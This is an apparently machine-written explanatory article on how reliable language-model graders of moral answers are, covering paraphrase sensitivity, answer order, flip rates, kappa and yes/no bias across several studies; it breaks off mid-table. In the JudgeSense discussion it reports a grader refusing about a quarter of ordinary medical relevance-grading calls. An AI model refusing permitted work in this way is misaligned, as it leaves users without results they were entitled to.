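# Reliability of automated moral grading under changes of prompt wording, answer order and sampling

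## How a language model grades a moral answer, and what makes a grade reliable

Automated moral grading is the use of one language model to score another model's free-text answers to moral questions. Researchers use it because human readers are slow and expensive, and a benchmark that puts a thousand dilemmas to a dozen models produces twelve thousand answers. The scoring model, together with its prompt and settings, is the grader (many papers call it an LLM judge). Its output on one item is a verdict, and a benchmark score is an average of many verdicts. If those verdicts would change when the instructions are reworded or the grader is run again, the score is unstable too.

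The method took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 general open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, compared with 81% agreement among the experts, and the practice spread quickly.

A maths benchmark can often do without a language model as grader, because a program can compare the final number with an answer key. Moral dilemmas rarely have a key, since careful people can defend more than one conclusion. For this reason, *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, scores the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, would give a thoughtful answer a low score for reaching another defensible conclusion, or for reaching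 the same one in different words. Grading is also harder for a language model because a dilemma has no single solution to include in the grading prompt. On ten maths questions, Zheng and colleagues cut the cases in which GPT-4 passed a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20 by having it solve the problem separately and then including its solution in the prompt.

### One answer in three formats

Take an invented case. Dana manages a bakery whose owner requires staff to throw away unsold bread. Luis, one of her bakers, has been taking it to a homeless shelter. The owner asks Dana directly whether anyone is breaking the rule. Should she tell him about Luis? A model replies:

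> Dana should tell the owner the truth. He asked her directly, and he has to be able to rely on her. But she should speak to Luis first, so he can own up himself. She should also tell the owner where the bread went and ask him to change the rule.

That text is the moral answer, and from here on not a word of it changes.

In pointwise grading, the grader scores a single answer on a numerical scale. The prompt contains an instruction, the dilemma, the answer and the scale. The MT-Bench instruction is to assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth impartially, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, so that a program can find it. For Dana's case, the output might be two sentences of comment and a 7. Such a prompt doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so the model has to supply that standard.

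Criterion grading breaks the judgment into pieces. Somebody writes a rubric for the dilemma in advance, and the grader decides for each line whether the answer meets it. The prompt holds the answer, one criterion and a question that permits only yes or no. A rubric for Dana's case might look like this, with weights for how much each line matters and a negative weight for something a good answer avoids:

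| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the owner asked directly and relies on Dana's honesty | +3 | met |
| Considers what Luis stands to lose | +2 | debatable |
| Considers why the owner might want the rule | +2 | not met |
| States clearly what Dana should do | +3 | met |
| Advises Dana to lie to the owner | −3 | not met |

A simple way to turn the verdicts into a score is to divide the weight that the answer handles correctly by the total weight, here 13. The score depends on how the grader judges the line about Luis. The answer gives him a chance to own up, which a generous reader could take as concern for his position, but it never mentions his job. The score is 11/13 (85%) if the grader returns "met" for this line and 9/13 (69%) if it returns "not met". Real rubrics tend to be longer, so one line usually changes the score less.

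Pairwise grading needs a second answer. Suppose another model wrote that Dana should refuse to name anyone, because Luis has harmed nobody and could be out of work by Friday. The prompt now contains the instruction, the dilemma and both answers, labelled A and B, and the grader outputs A, B or a tie. A verdict of "A" means only that the grader preferred the first answer to the second, and both could still be excellent or both poor.

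Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and ten models already make 45 pairs for every dilemma. Pointwise grading scales better, but Zheng and colleagues cautioned that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to drift more than relative ones when the grading model changes. Criterion grading depends on the rubric, which somebody has to write for each dilemma.

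### What can change while the answer stays fixed

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, describes a grading trial as a random mapping. A question, the answers, a prompt template and a group of settings go in, and a verdict comes out, possibly a different one each time. With the moral answer held fixed, four things can still move:

- The instructions. "Act as an impartial judge" and "act as a fair evaluator" ask for the same thing in different words.
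- The order, when the prompt shows two answers. Dana's truth-telling answer can stand first or second, and many graders lean towards one position whatever it holds (position bias).
- The temperature. A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or piece of a word, after another, and temperature controls how random each choice is. Zero means always taking the most probable token, although repeated calls at zero do not always match in practice.
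- The run. Somebody sends exactly the same prompt with exactly the same settings a second time.

None of these has any bearing on how good the advice to Dana is, so a perfectly reliable grader would ignore them all.

Variation in the answering model is separate from variation in the grader. The answering model may advise Dana to keep quiet when it is given the bakery dilemma again. That new answer may deserve a different score, so a different score does not show that the grader is unreliable. A team that regenerates and regrades all the answers in a benchmark therefore cannot tell whether a change in scores came from the answering model or the grader. To measure the grader's variation alone, the team has to save one set of answers and grade it repeatedly.

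Much of the published evidence concerns models that grade general answers, such as essays, code and explanations of science. In other studies, a model judges a dilemma itself (should Dana tell?) and has no answer to grade. Both kinds of study tell us about moral grading only by analogy.

### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable to the extent that the same answer gets the same verdict when irrelevant conditions change. Its validity is how well the verdict measures the moral quality that the benchmark's designers want to measure.

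The rubric line about the owner's reasons for his rule shows that a grader can be perfectly reliable on an item and still wrong on every run. The answer contains nothing about those reasons, so the correct verdict is "not met". A grader that returns "met" whenever an answer mentions both the owner and the rule would return "met" in twenty runs out of twenty, and rewording the instructions or lowering the temperature would not change the verdict.

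Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested whether seven graders of scientific claims kept their verdicts when an edit changed only the style, and changed them when an edit altered what the claim covered or how firmly it committed to it. Human annotators decided which edits should affect the verdict. At a comparable setting, the graders held steady under 94.5% of the harmless edits but reacted to only 31.9% of the ones that mattered. The results may differ for moral answers. An equivalent test would delete the advice to speak to Luis first and check whether the verdict on the line about Luis changes.

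Agreement among several graders does not make their grades valid. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a factuality check on a group of cooperating AI agents. The check was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the grader's question covered any incompatible statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable models showed the same fault when scored the same way. The fault also varied with the conditions being compared, so it biased the comparison instead of only adding noise.

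Reliability is still worth checking first, because checking it requires no agreement about the right verdict. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a grader to prove consistent across variations of its prompt before it is compared with human judgment. Validity is harder to establish, because it needs a human standard, which can itself be weak. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point to two decades of text-evaluation studies that often gave human raters vague criteria or none. Those studies concerned qualities such as fluency, and there is little reason to expect raters to find moral quality easier to judge.

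### Random noise and systematic shift

Random noise is variation in verdicts that averages out over many items or runs. A systematic shift moves many verdicts in the same direction, so adding items or runs does not remove it.

Averaging over more answers reduces random noise but not a bias shared by every score. As a hypothetical example, suppose each pointwise score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The noise in the average of 100 scores then has a standard deviation of 0.6/√100, or 0.06 points. But if one phrasing of the instructions adds half a point to every score, the average is half a point too high whether it covers 100 answers or 100,000.

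Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. This division is less clear-cut when grading conditions vary. A prompt phrasing that shifts scores by half a point introduces systematic error, but it also makes the grading less reliable, because the same answer gets a different score under a condition that should not matter. Repeated runs under that phrasing alone would not reveal the shift.

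Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found that a model grading science answers against a checklist was too lenient. Zhu constructed 210 short answers so that every line of a ten-line checklist had a known correct verdict, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them; 180 yielded usable output. The model accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A typical answer lacked about four and a half elements, so the leniency came to 0.46 elements of undeserved credit per answer. The errors were concentrated in a few checklist lines, with five of the 130 lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors.

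Zhu mainly criticizes the habit of borrowing reliability coefficients from educational testing. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts, so it can hardly be a measure of the grader. Any coefficient that divides the true variation among answers by the true variation plus the error has the same problem. If a grader's error variance is 0.36, the coefficient is 1.44/1.80, or 0.8, on answers whose true quality has a variance of 1.44. For the same grader, it falls to 0.5 on answers of more similar quality, with a variance of 0.36. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a coefficient of this family below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that the coefficient depends partly on which answers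 were in the sample, as the example shows.

### Flip rate and Cohen's kappa

Flip rate works on one item at a time. It is the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common verdict}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

Suppose a grader compares the two bakery answers 20 times, with the same prompt, order and temperature. It picks the truth-telling answer 13 times and the other 5 times, and returns a tie twice. The flip rate is 1 − 13/20, or 35%.

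The flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree with each other. If the shares above are the true probabilities, two fresh runs match with probability 0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10², or about 0.50, so they disagree about half the time. The flip rate is also coarse when there are few repeats. With two runs and a yes-or-no verdict, it can only be 0% or 50%. An average flip rate also depends on the items. Yagubyan, whose formula this is, deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, where flips are most likely, and only two of the 29 tasks concerned ethics. For pointwise scores, the standard deviation is more informative than the flip rate, which counts a move from 7 to 8 the same as a move from 7 to 2.

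Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts on many items. Raw agreement flatters graders, because two raters who both say "met" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Kappa subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and values below 0 are worse than chance. Say a grader and a human expert each decide whether 100 answers to the bakery dilemma consider what Luis stands to lose:

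| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 60 | 15 |
| Grader: not met | 5 | 20 |

The grader and the expert agree on 80 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. The grader returns "met" for 75% of the answers and the expert for 65%. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.75 × 0.65 of cases and "not met" in 0.25 × 0.35, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.575. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575), or about 0.53.

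The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both said "met" on 78 answers, both said "not met" on 2, and they disagreed on the other 20, with each saying "met" on 10 of those, each would say "met" 88% of the time. Chance agreement would then be about 0.79 and kappa about 0.05. This pattern can occur when nearly every answer meets a rubric line, so raw agreement on such a line is weak evidence that the grader can tell the answers apart.

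Kappa measures reliability when it is calculated between two runs of one grader, or between two phrasings of its instructions, and bears on validity when it is calculated between a grader and human experts. A kappa value alone, such as the 0.53 for the table above, does not show the direction of the disagreements. In that table, the grader passed 15 answers that the expert failed and failed only 5 that the expert passed, which suggests that the grader is lenient.

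## Rewording the grader's instructions

Only some rewordings of a grader's instructions change their meaning. In the rubric line about Luis, "Does the answer consider what Luis stands to lose?" and "Does the answer take into account what Luis could lose?" mean the same thing, so a grader whose verdict changes between them is unreliable. A third version, "Does the answer give enough weight to what Luis stands to lose?", is stricter. An answer can mention Luis's position in half a sentence and still give it too little weight, so a grader that returns "met" for the first prompt and "not met" for the third may be right both times.

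The same goes for scores on a whole answer. Advice to ask the owner to change his rule may be ethically sound but have no chance of working. A grader could fairly score it higher when told to rate how ethical it is than when told to rate how ethical and feasible it is. The gap between the two scores shows how much weight the grader gives to feasibility and does not measure its consistency.

### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

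In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tried to isolate pure paraphrases. They wrote five short instructions for each of four grading tasks and formed all ten possible pairs within each task. A script then checked that the two instructions in each pair permitted the same answers, named the same quality and were not near-copies, and that no answer word had opposite meanings in them.

The check on opposite meanings corrects a mistake in the first version of the benchmark, which has since been withdrawn. One instruction in that version asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO. For other instructions it was YES, and the benchmark counted a grader that answered both correctly as contradicting itself. The mistake came to light because nearly every grader had the same flip rate. Graders usually differ in how consistent they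 are, so a rate that doesn't vary between them probably comes from the prompts.

No script can establish that two instructions call for the same judgment. "Factually correct" and "accurate" look like synonyms, but one may make a particular model grade slightly more strictly. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent rater has scored their forty pairs. Models unanimously approved the pairs in a check, but the researchers discount this result because the models had consulted the code that generated the pairs instead of judging the wording. If some pairs differ in meaning, the study overstates the graders' unreliability.

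It is harder to reword grading instructions without changing their meaning when the answers being graded concern moral questions. For comparing two chatbot responses, the JudgeSense instructions ask for the "better" response, the one "of higher quality" or the "stronger" one. These mean much the same thing for two explanations of photosynthesis. They may not for the two bakery answers, since a reader could think that the truth-telling answer is more strongly argued but the other gives better advice. A practical way to detect that two instructions are not equivalent is to show them to people side by side, before any grading, and ask them to look for an answer that deserves different verdicts under the two.

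### How often a paraphrase changes the verdict

JudgeSense uses 880 items and 25 graders from eight developers, none of them OpenAI. The items are general texts and include no moral answers. The graders returned only a label, and all but one ran at temperature zero.

Even at zero, a grader may give two verdicts on the same prompt, so a changed verdict after rewording is not yet evidence that the wording mattered. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each item to each grader four times, twice with each phrasing. Their measure subtracts the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between reworded ones:

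$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts match. When Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of summaries twice, its ratings matched on every item with identical prompts and on 66.8% of items with reworded prompts.

| Task | Nearest format in moral grading | Average change in agreement (points) | Loss reliably above 2 points? |
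|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | pointwise | −18.1 | yes |
| Decide whether a statement is true | criterion | −5.7 | yes |
| Choose the better of two responses | pairwise | −4.5 | not established |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | pairwise | −3.4 | not established |

The test behind the last column accounts for the tendency of models from the same developer to share weaknesses. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the two-point threshold after seeing the first grader's results, and they note that only the coherence task would clear a five-point threshold.

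If the figure for true-or-false statements also applied to moral rubrics, rewording the question would change about one verdict in a 20-line rubric, beyond the changes caused by the grader's ordinary noise. The real figure could well be higher, because a line about what Luis stands to lose is more open to interpretation than a factual statement.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which has four boundaries between ratings, while a yes-or-no question has only one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. Asking a yes-or-no question does not make the grader's judgment steadier. A grader can go from nearly certain to barely convinced and still answer "yes", which would count as perfect agreement.

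Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a grader returns verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one phrasing and $q_k$ under the other. Two independent runs agree across the phrasings with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs of the same phrasing agree, averaged over the two phrasings, with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

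Suppose a grader passes a borderline answer 90% of the time under one phrasing and 60% under the other. Two verdicts agree 58% of the time across the phrasings and an average of 67% of the time within one phrasing, so the measured loss is 9 points, although the chance of a pass has fallen by 30 points. If the pass rate of a grader with no noise fell by 30 points on a set of answers, at least 30% of its verdicts would have changed, and its measured loss would be at least 30 points.

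For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results from a grader that agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of grader and task. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sends items in batches and does not give access to the temperature setting. The model's measured loss on coherence fell from 20.6 points to 12.4, but its agreement with itself also fell, from 99.8% to 68.4%, so the smaller loss did not mean it had become steadier.

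Rewording affects some graders much more than others. Among results that pass the 90% bar, the loss on coherence ranges from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama. Model size did not predict the loss within Qwen3, the one family tested at three sizes. The effect also depends on the items. On Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

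The measure also counts changed verdicts without regard to direction, so anyone running a benchmark cannot use it to distinguish a systematic shift from changes that cancel out. JudgeSense cannot show whether any of its instructions is stricter than another, because each item appears under only one pair of instructions.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua and colleagues (2025), whose argument Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise, contend that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. Two common methods are comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options and using a program to search its output for an exact string. A model that writes "the second option" when the program is searching for "B" gets no credit, even though its choice was right. A new prompt template can change how often that happens without changing the model's choices.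 Hua and colleagues report that scores vary less across templates when a language model does the grading, presumably because it can recognise the same answer in different words.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this compares ways of scoring a model but doesn't examine the scorer. Even if a grader corrects for variation in other models' answers, someone still has to measure how much variation the grader adds. That seems right, and the two findings are compatible, because a model grader can remove a large error caused by string matching and introduce a smaller one.

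The complaint about rigid matching applies to one part of JudgeSense. The study counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, 32.7% of outputs were unreadable under one set of phrasings and 12.2% under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat that result as evidence about wording. The complaint does not apply to the coherence result, where at most 1% of any grader's ratings were unreadable.

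Sonnet 4.5 also refused 24.7% of the relevance calls, which concerned medical passages about COVID-19, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. Rewording the instructions can change whether a grader answers at all. Dilemmas about abuse or suicide could plausibly cause similar refusals, and a score computed only from the verdicts given would then leave out the most sensitive cases.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

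Unlike the one-line instructions in JudgeSense, a full grading prompt may give the grader a role, ask for reasoning, describe each score level, label the levels with numbers or letters, and include a reference answer. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) varied the last three in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They became interested after finding, while using a grader on a financial advice assistant, that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

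They had five graders score 5,421 answers from four general benchmarks on a five-point scale. The baseline prompt described the levels from 1 up to 5, used ordinary numerals and had no reference answer. It asked for written feedback before the score. Their flip rate is the share of answers whose score differs from the baseline score, so it compares two verdicts and has no most common verdict in it. These are the flip rates, in per cent, on the largest of the four sets, the 2,780 answers of BiGGen Bench:

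| Grader | Levels listed 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Reversing the list of levels altered almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, even though the standard stayed the same. Most of the changes were small. The scores that changed shifted by about 1.2 points on average, and the average shift across all answers was 0.29 points.

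Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not repeat the baseline prompt, so their flip rates include whatever noise remained. JudgeSense, which includes both Qwen3 graders, gives a rough idea of how large that noise could be. On its five-point task, with identical prompts at temperature zero, Qwen3-8B changed 27% of its ratings and Qwen3-32B about 2%. The tasks and set-ups differ, so subtracting these figures from the flip rates would not be valid. Still, noise could explain most of the flips for Qwen3-8B, but probably not for Qwen3-32B.

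About a fifth of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench changed under the four changes of order and label, but the scores agreed with human scores about as well as before. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 under the baseline and between 0.563 and 0.595 under the four changes. A team that validates its prompt by this correlation could therefore approve several prompts that produce different scores for hundreds of answers.

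Li and colleagues recommend unconventional prompts, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, and warn against random order. The evidence for this is weak, because the gains are small and vary by grader, and random order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation on three of the four benchmarks.

Unlike rewording, a reference answer adds information to the prompt, so much of the change in the last column may be improvement. Agreement with human scores was at or near its best when the reference answer had full marks. But with lower-scoring references, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give other answers scores close to the reference's. Even a full-mark reference carries a risk in moral grading. If the prompt includes an answer that tells Dana to be honest and gives it a 5, the grader may mark down a well-argued case for silence because it reaches a different conclusion. Li and colleagues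 did not test answers of that kind.

Neither study's prompts include a role line, so the studies cannot show whether "act as an impartial judge" and "act as a fair evaluator" produce the same verdicts.

### Longer prompts and stricter graders

Teams often respond to inconsistent grades by writing a longer prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared three levels of prompt detail across ten recent reasoning models. The base prompt gives a minimal instruction. The short version gives fuller instructions and a few examples. The long version adds scoring or classification principles, more examples and a step-by-step reasoning procedure. The longer prompts spell out a standard that the base prompt leaves to the model, so the three versions are not paraphrases of one another.

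In one experiment, the graders saw 600 answers to very hard exam questions, along with the correct solutions, and decided whether each answer was right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. The prompt's level of detail barely affected accuracy, but it did affect the kind of mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

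The fall looks large because it is a percentage of a small number of errors. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the base prompt, about 17 of these would be wrong answers passed and 4 would be right answers failed, so the grader would pass about 13 too many. With the long prompt, the split would be about 11 to 10, so it would pass about one too many. The pass rate therefore differs by about two percentage points between the prompts. This shift is small but systematic, and it could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher if a team graded them with different prompts.

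The accuracy figure is probably too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting agreed on it, and a person decided only the 47 items with less agreement. On those items, changing the level of detail altered 17.5% of verdicts, compared with 2.5% overall. This difference is partly due to how the 47 items were selected, since they are the ones on which the graders disagreed, but it shows that an overall average can hide much more frequent changes on contested items.

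A second experiment, closer to moral judgment, had the same ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, with human ratings as the standard. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and the models' toxicity ratings were also more sensitive to the prompt. Changing the prompt's level of detail moved a model's average toxicity rating by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.05 for sentiment. Longer prompts brought the toxicity ratings closer to the human ones.

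The choice of scale affected toxicity ratings more than the level of detail did. Changing the scale alone moved a grader's average by up to 0.93 points after conversion to the common seven-point range. Most of this effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which graders rated sentences as more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that graders treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. New labels can thus change the meaning of a scale even when the number of levels stays the same. A moral scale from −3 to 3 could have the same problem, with graders taking zero to mean morally neutral rather than middling in quality.

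These results don't isolate the effect of asking for reasoning, because the long prompt adds principles and examples along with the reasoning procedure. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. Going from medium to low changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and leniency by 2.3, and neither change was statistically significant. That comparison tested the amount of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show what a written request for reasoning would do.

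### Naming different moral criteria

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models choose among courses of action in moral dilemmas, not how they grade essays. Each of its 307 dilemmas comes with two opposed options, a compromise between them, and a "reframed" alternative that changes the terms of the conflict. In the bakery case, the opposed options would be to name Luis or to keep quiet. A compromise might be to tell the owner where the bread goes without naming anyone, and a reframed alternative might be to have the shelter propose a donation scheme to the owner.

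The main prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. Choi and colleagues suspected that the last two criteria favoured the added alternatives, so they ran 12 models on four other versions of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas on which a model chose either the compromise or the reframed alternative. The averages are simple means of the 12 published rates.

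| Prompt version | Average of 12 models | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ethical, feasible, resolves the conflict) | 57.9 | 66.1 | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Neutral | 49.3 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 53.4 |
| Ethical only | 51.5 | 68.8 | 40.7 | 60.3 |
| Ethical and feasible | 57.0 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 66.8 |
| Conflict resolution | 60.1 | 67.8 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

All 12 models chose the alternatives less often under the neutral prompt than under either the original or the conflict-resolution prompt. Adding "feasible" to "ethical" raised the rate for every model except GPT-5, whose rate fell by 0.6 points, or about two dilemmas. Across the five prompts, GPT-4o's rate varied by 18 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 4.

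Choi and colleagues did not report repeated runs of each prompt, so a difference of a point or two for a single model means little. But random noise is unlikely to shift 12 models in the same direction. More likely, the models roughly followed their prompts. A compromise is often more workable than either extreme, so a model told to give weight to workability has a reason to choose it more often. If so, these shifts are not evidence of unreliability.

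A grader may well respond to criteria in the same way. The answer in which Dana speaks to Luis first is something of a compromise, and it might score higher under a prompt that mentions feasibility than under one that mentions only ethics. Two benchmarks could then rank the same models differently even if their graders were perfectly consistent, because only one would reward workable advice. Averaging scores from the two prompts would not fix this, since the average would correspond to neither standard. The designers have to decide whether feasibility counts and write the decision into the prompt. They can then paraphrase that prompt to measure how reliably the grader applies it.

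## Yes-or-no questions: separating the word, its printed place and the verdict

In criterion grading, the verdict is often a single word. Graders in *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, receive an answer and a criterion and reply Yes or No. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, lets the grader choose MET, UNMET or a third option for criteria it cannot assess.

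Suppose the rubric line about Luis becomes "Does the answer consider what Luis stands to lose? Answer yes or no." A "yes" is then the verdict that the answer does so, but it is also a particular word and the option printed first. A grader that favours the word "yes", or whichever option comes first, could return "met" even if the answer never considers what Luis stands to lose.

A lean towards "met" raises scores where most of the rubric's weight is on positive lines and lowers them where most of it is on negative ones, because "met" on a negative criterion, such as "Advises Dana to lie to the owner", lowers the score. This is easy to confuse, and *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, includes a long explanation of it in the grader's instructions. With the weights in the bakery rubric, a grader that returned "met" for every line would give any answer 10/13 (77%), and one that returned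 "not met" for every line would give any answer 3/13 (23%).

### Asking for approval and for opposition

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in models that answered moral dilemmas themselves instead of grading answers.

The study uses 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which vary the model and the amount of reasoning requested, and made 1,353,104 calls, all at temperature 1. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet. The large number of calls makes the figure for each dilemma precise, but any generalisation to other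 dilemmas rests on only 18 cases.

The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word. For the bakery, they would be "Do you approve of Dana telling the owner about Luis?" and "Do you oppose Dana telling the owner about Luis?" A model that supports telling him should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Let $p_+$ be the probability that it supports telling him when "yes" expresses support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Huang combines them in two ways:

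$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The sum, $z$, estimates the model's stance, and the difference, $b$, estimates its bias. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the approval question 30% of the time and "no" to the opposition question 90% of the time. The first result alone would suggest that the model is against telling the owner, and the second alone that it is strongly in favour. Together they give $z = 0.2$, mild support, and $b = -0.6$, a strong lean towards "no". A model that answered "no" to everything would have a stance of 0 and a bias of −1.

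One objection is that approving and opposing are not true opposites, since somebody with no firm view could honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang accepts that treating them as opposites is an assumption, but points out that the models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of cases when they answered in their own words. However, at least one of the free-text prompts required the model to decide, which weakens this evidence. A comparison between two models is more persuasive. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet only Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no". If indecision caused the lean, both models should have shown it.

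### Separating position from word

An approve/oppose pair shows that a model leans towards "no", but the cause could be the word or its place in the prompt. Huang therefore ran every pair twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Call the bias $d_{yf}$ in the first case and $d_{nf}$ in the second. A pull towards a printed position changes sign when the order changes, while a pull towards a word does not, so

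$$d_{yf} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})}_{\text{word}}$$

A conventional check measures the left-hand side, since most prompts print "yes" first. This apparent contrast, as Huang calls it, was −0.91 for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off, the largest in the study. The word contributed −0.70 and its position −0.21.

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the questions when "yes" was printed first, whether they asked about approval or opposition. The negative position term means that the model tended to choose the option printed last. When "no" was printed first, this tendency favoured "yes", and the share of "no" answers fell to about 74%. These figures are less reliable than the others because Huang's program could not read about a fifth of the model's replies, and only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions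 were complete.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a lean towards the word "no", in a different task. Models judged whether texts were positive or negative, and "yes" meant positive in one condition and negative in another. The paper separately reports a lean towards negative judgments.

### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

Huang separated the word "yes" from the act of affirming by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters. Changing the printed order cannot do this, because "yes" affirms in either order. In half the prompts A stood for yes and B for no, and the other half reversed this. Combining the two letter assignments with the approve and oppose wordings and the two printed orders gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels the effects of the letter, the position and the model's stance, leaving verdict attachment, a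 preference for affirming whatever the question proposes.

| Configuration | Apparent contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
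| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

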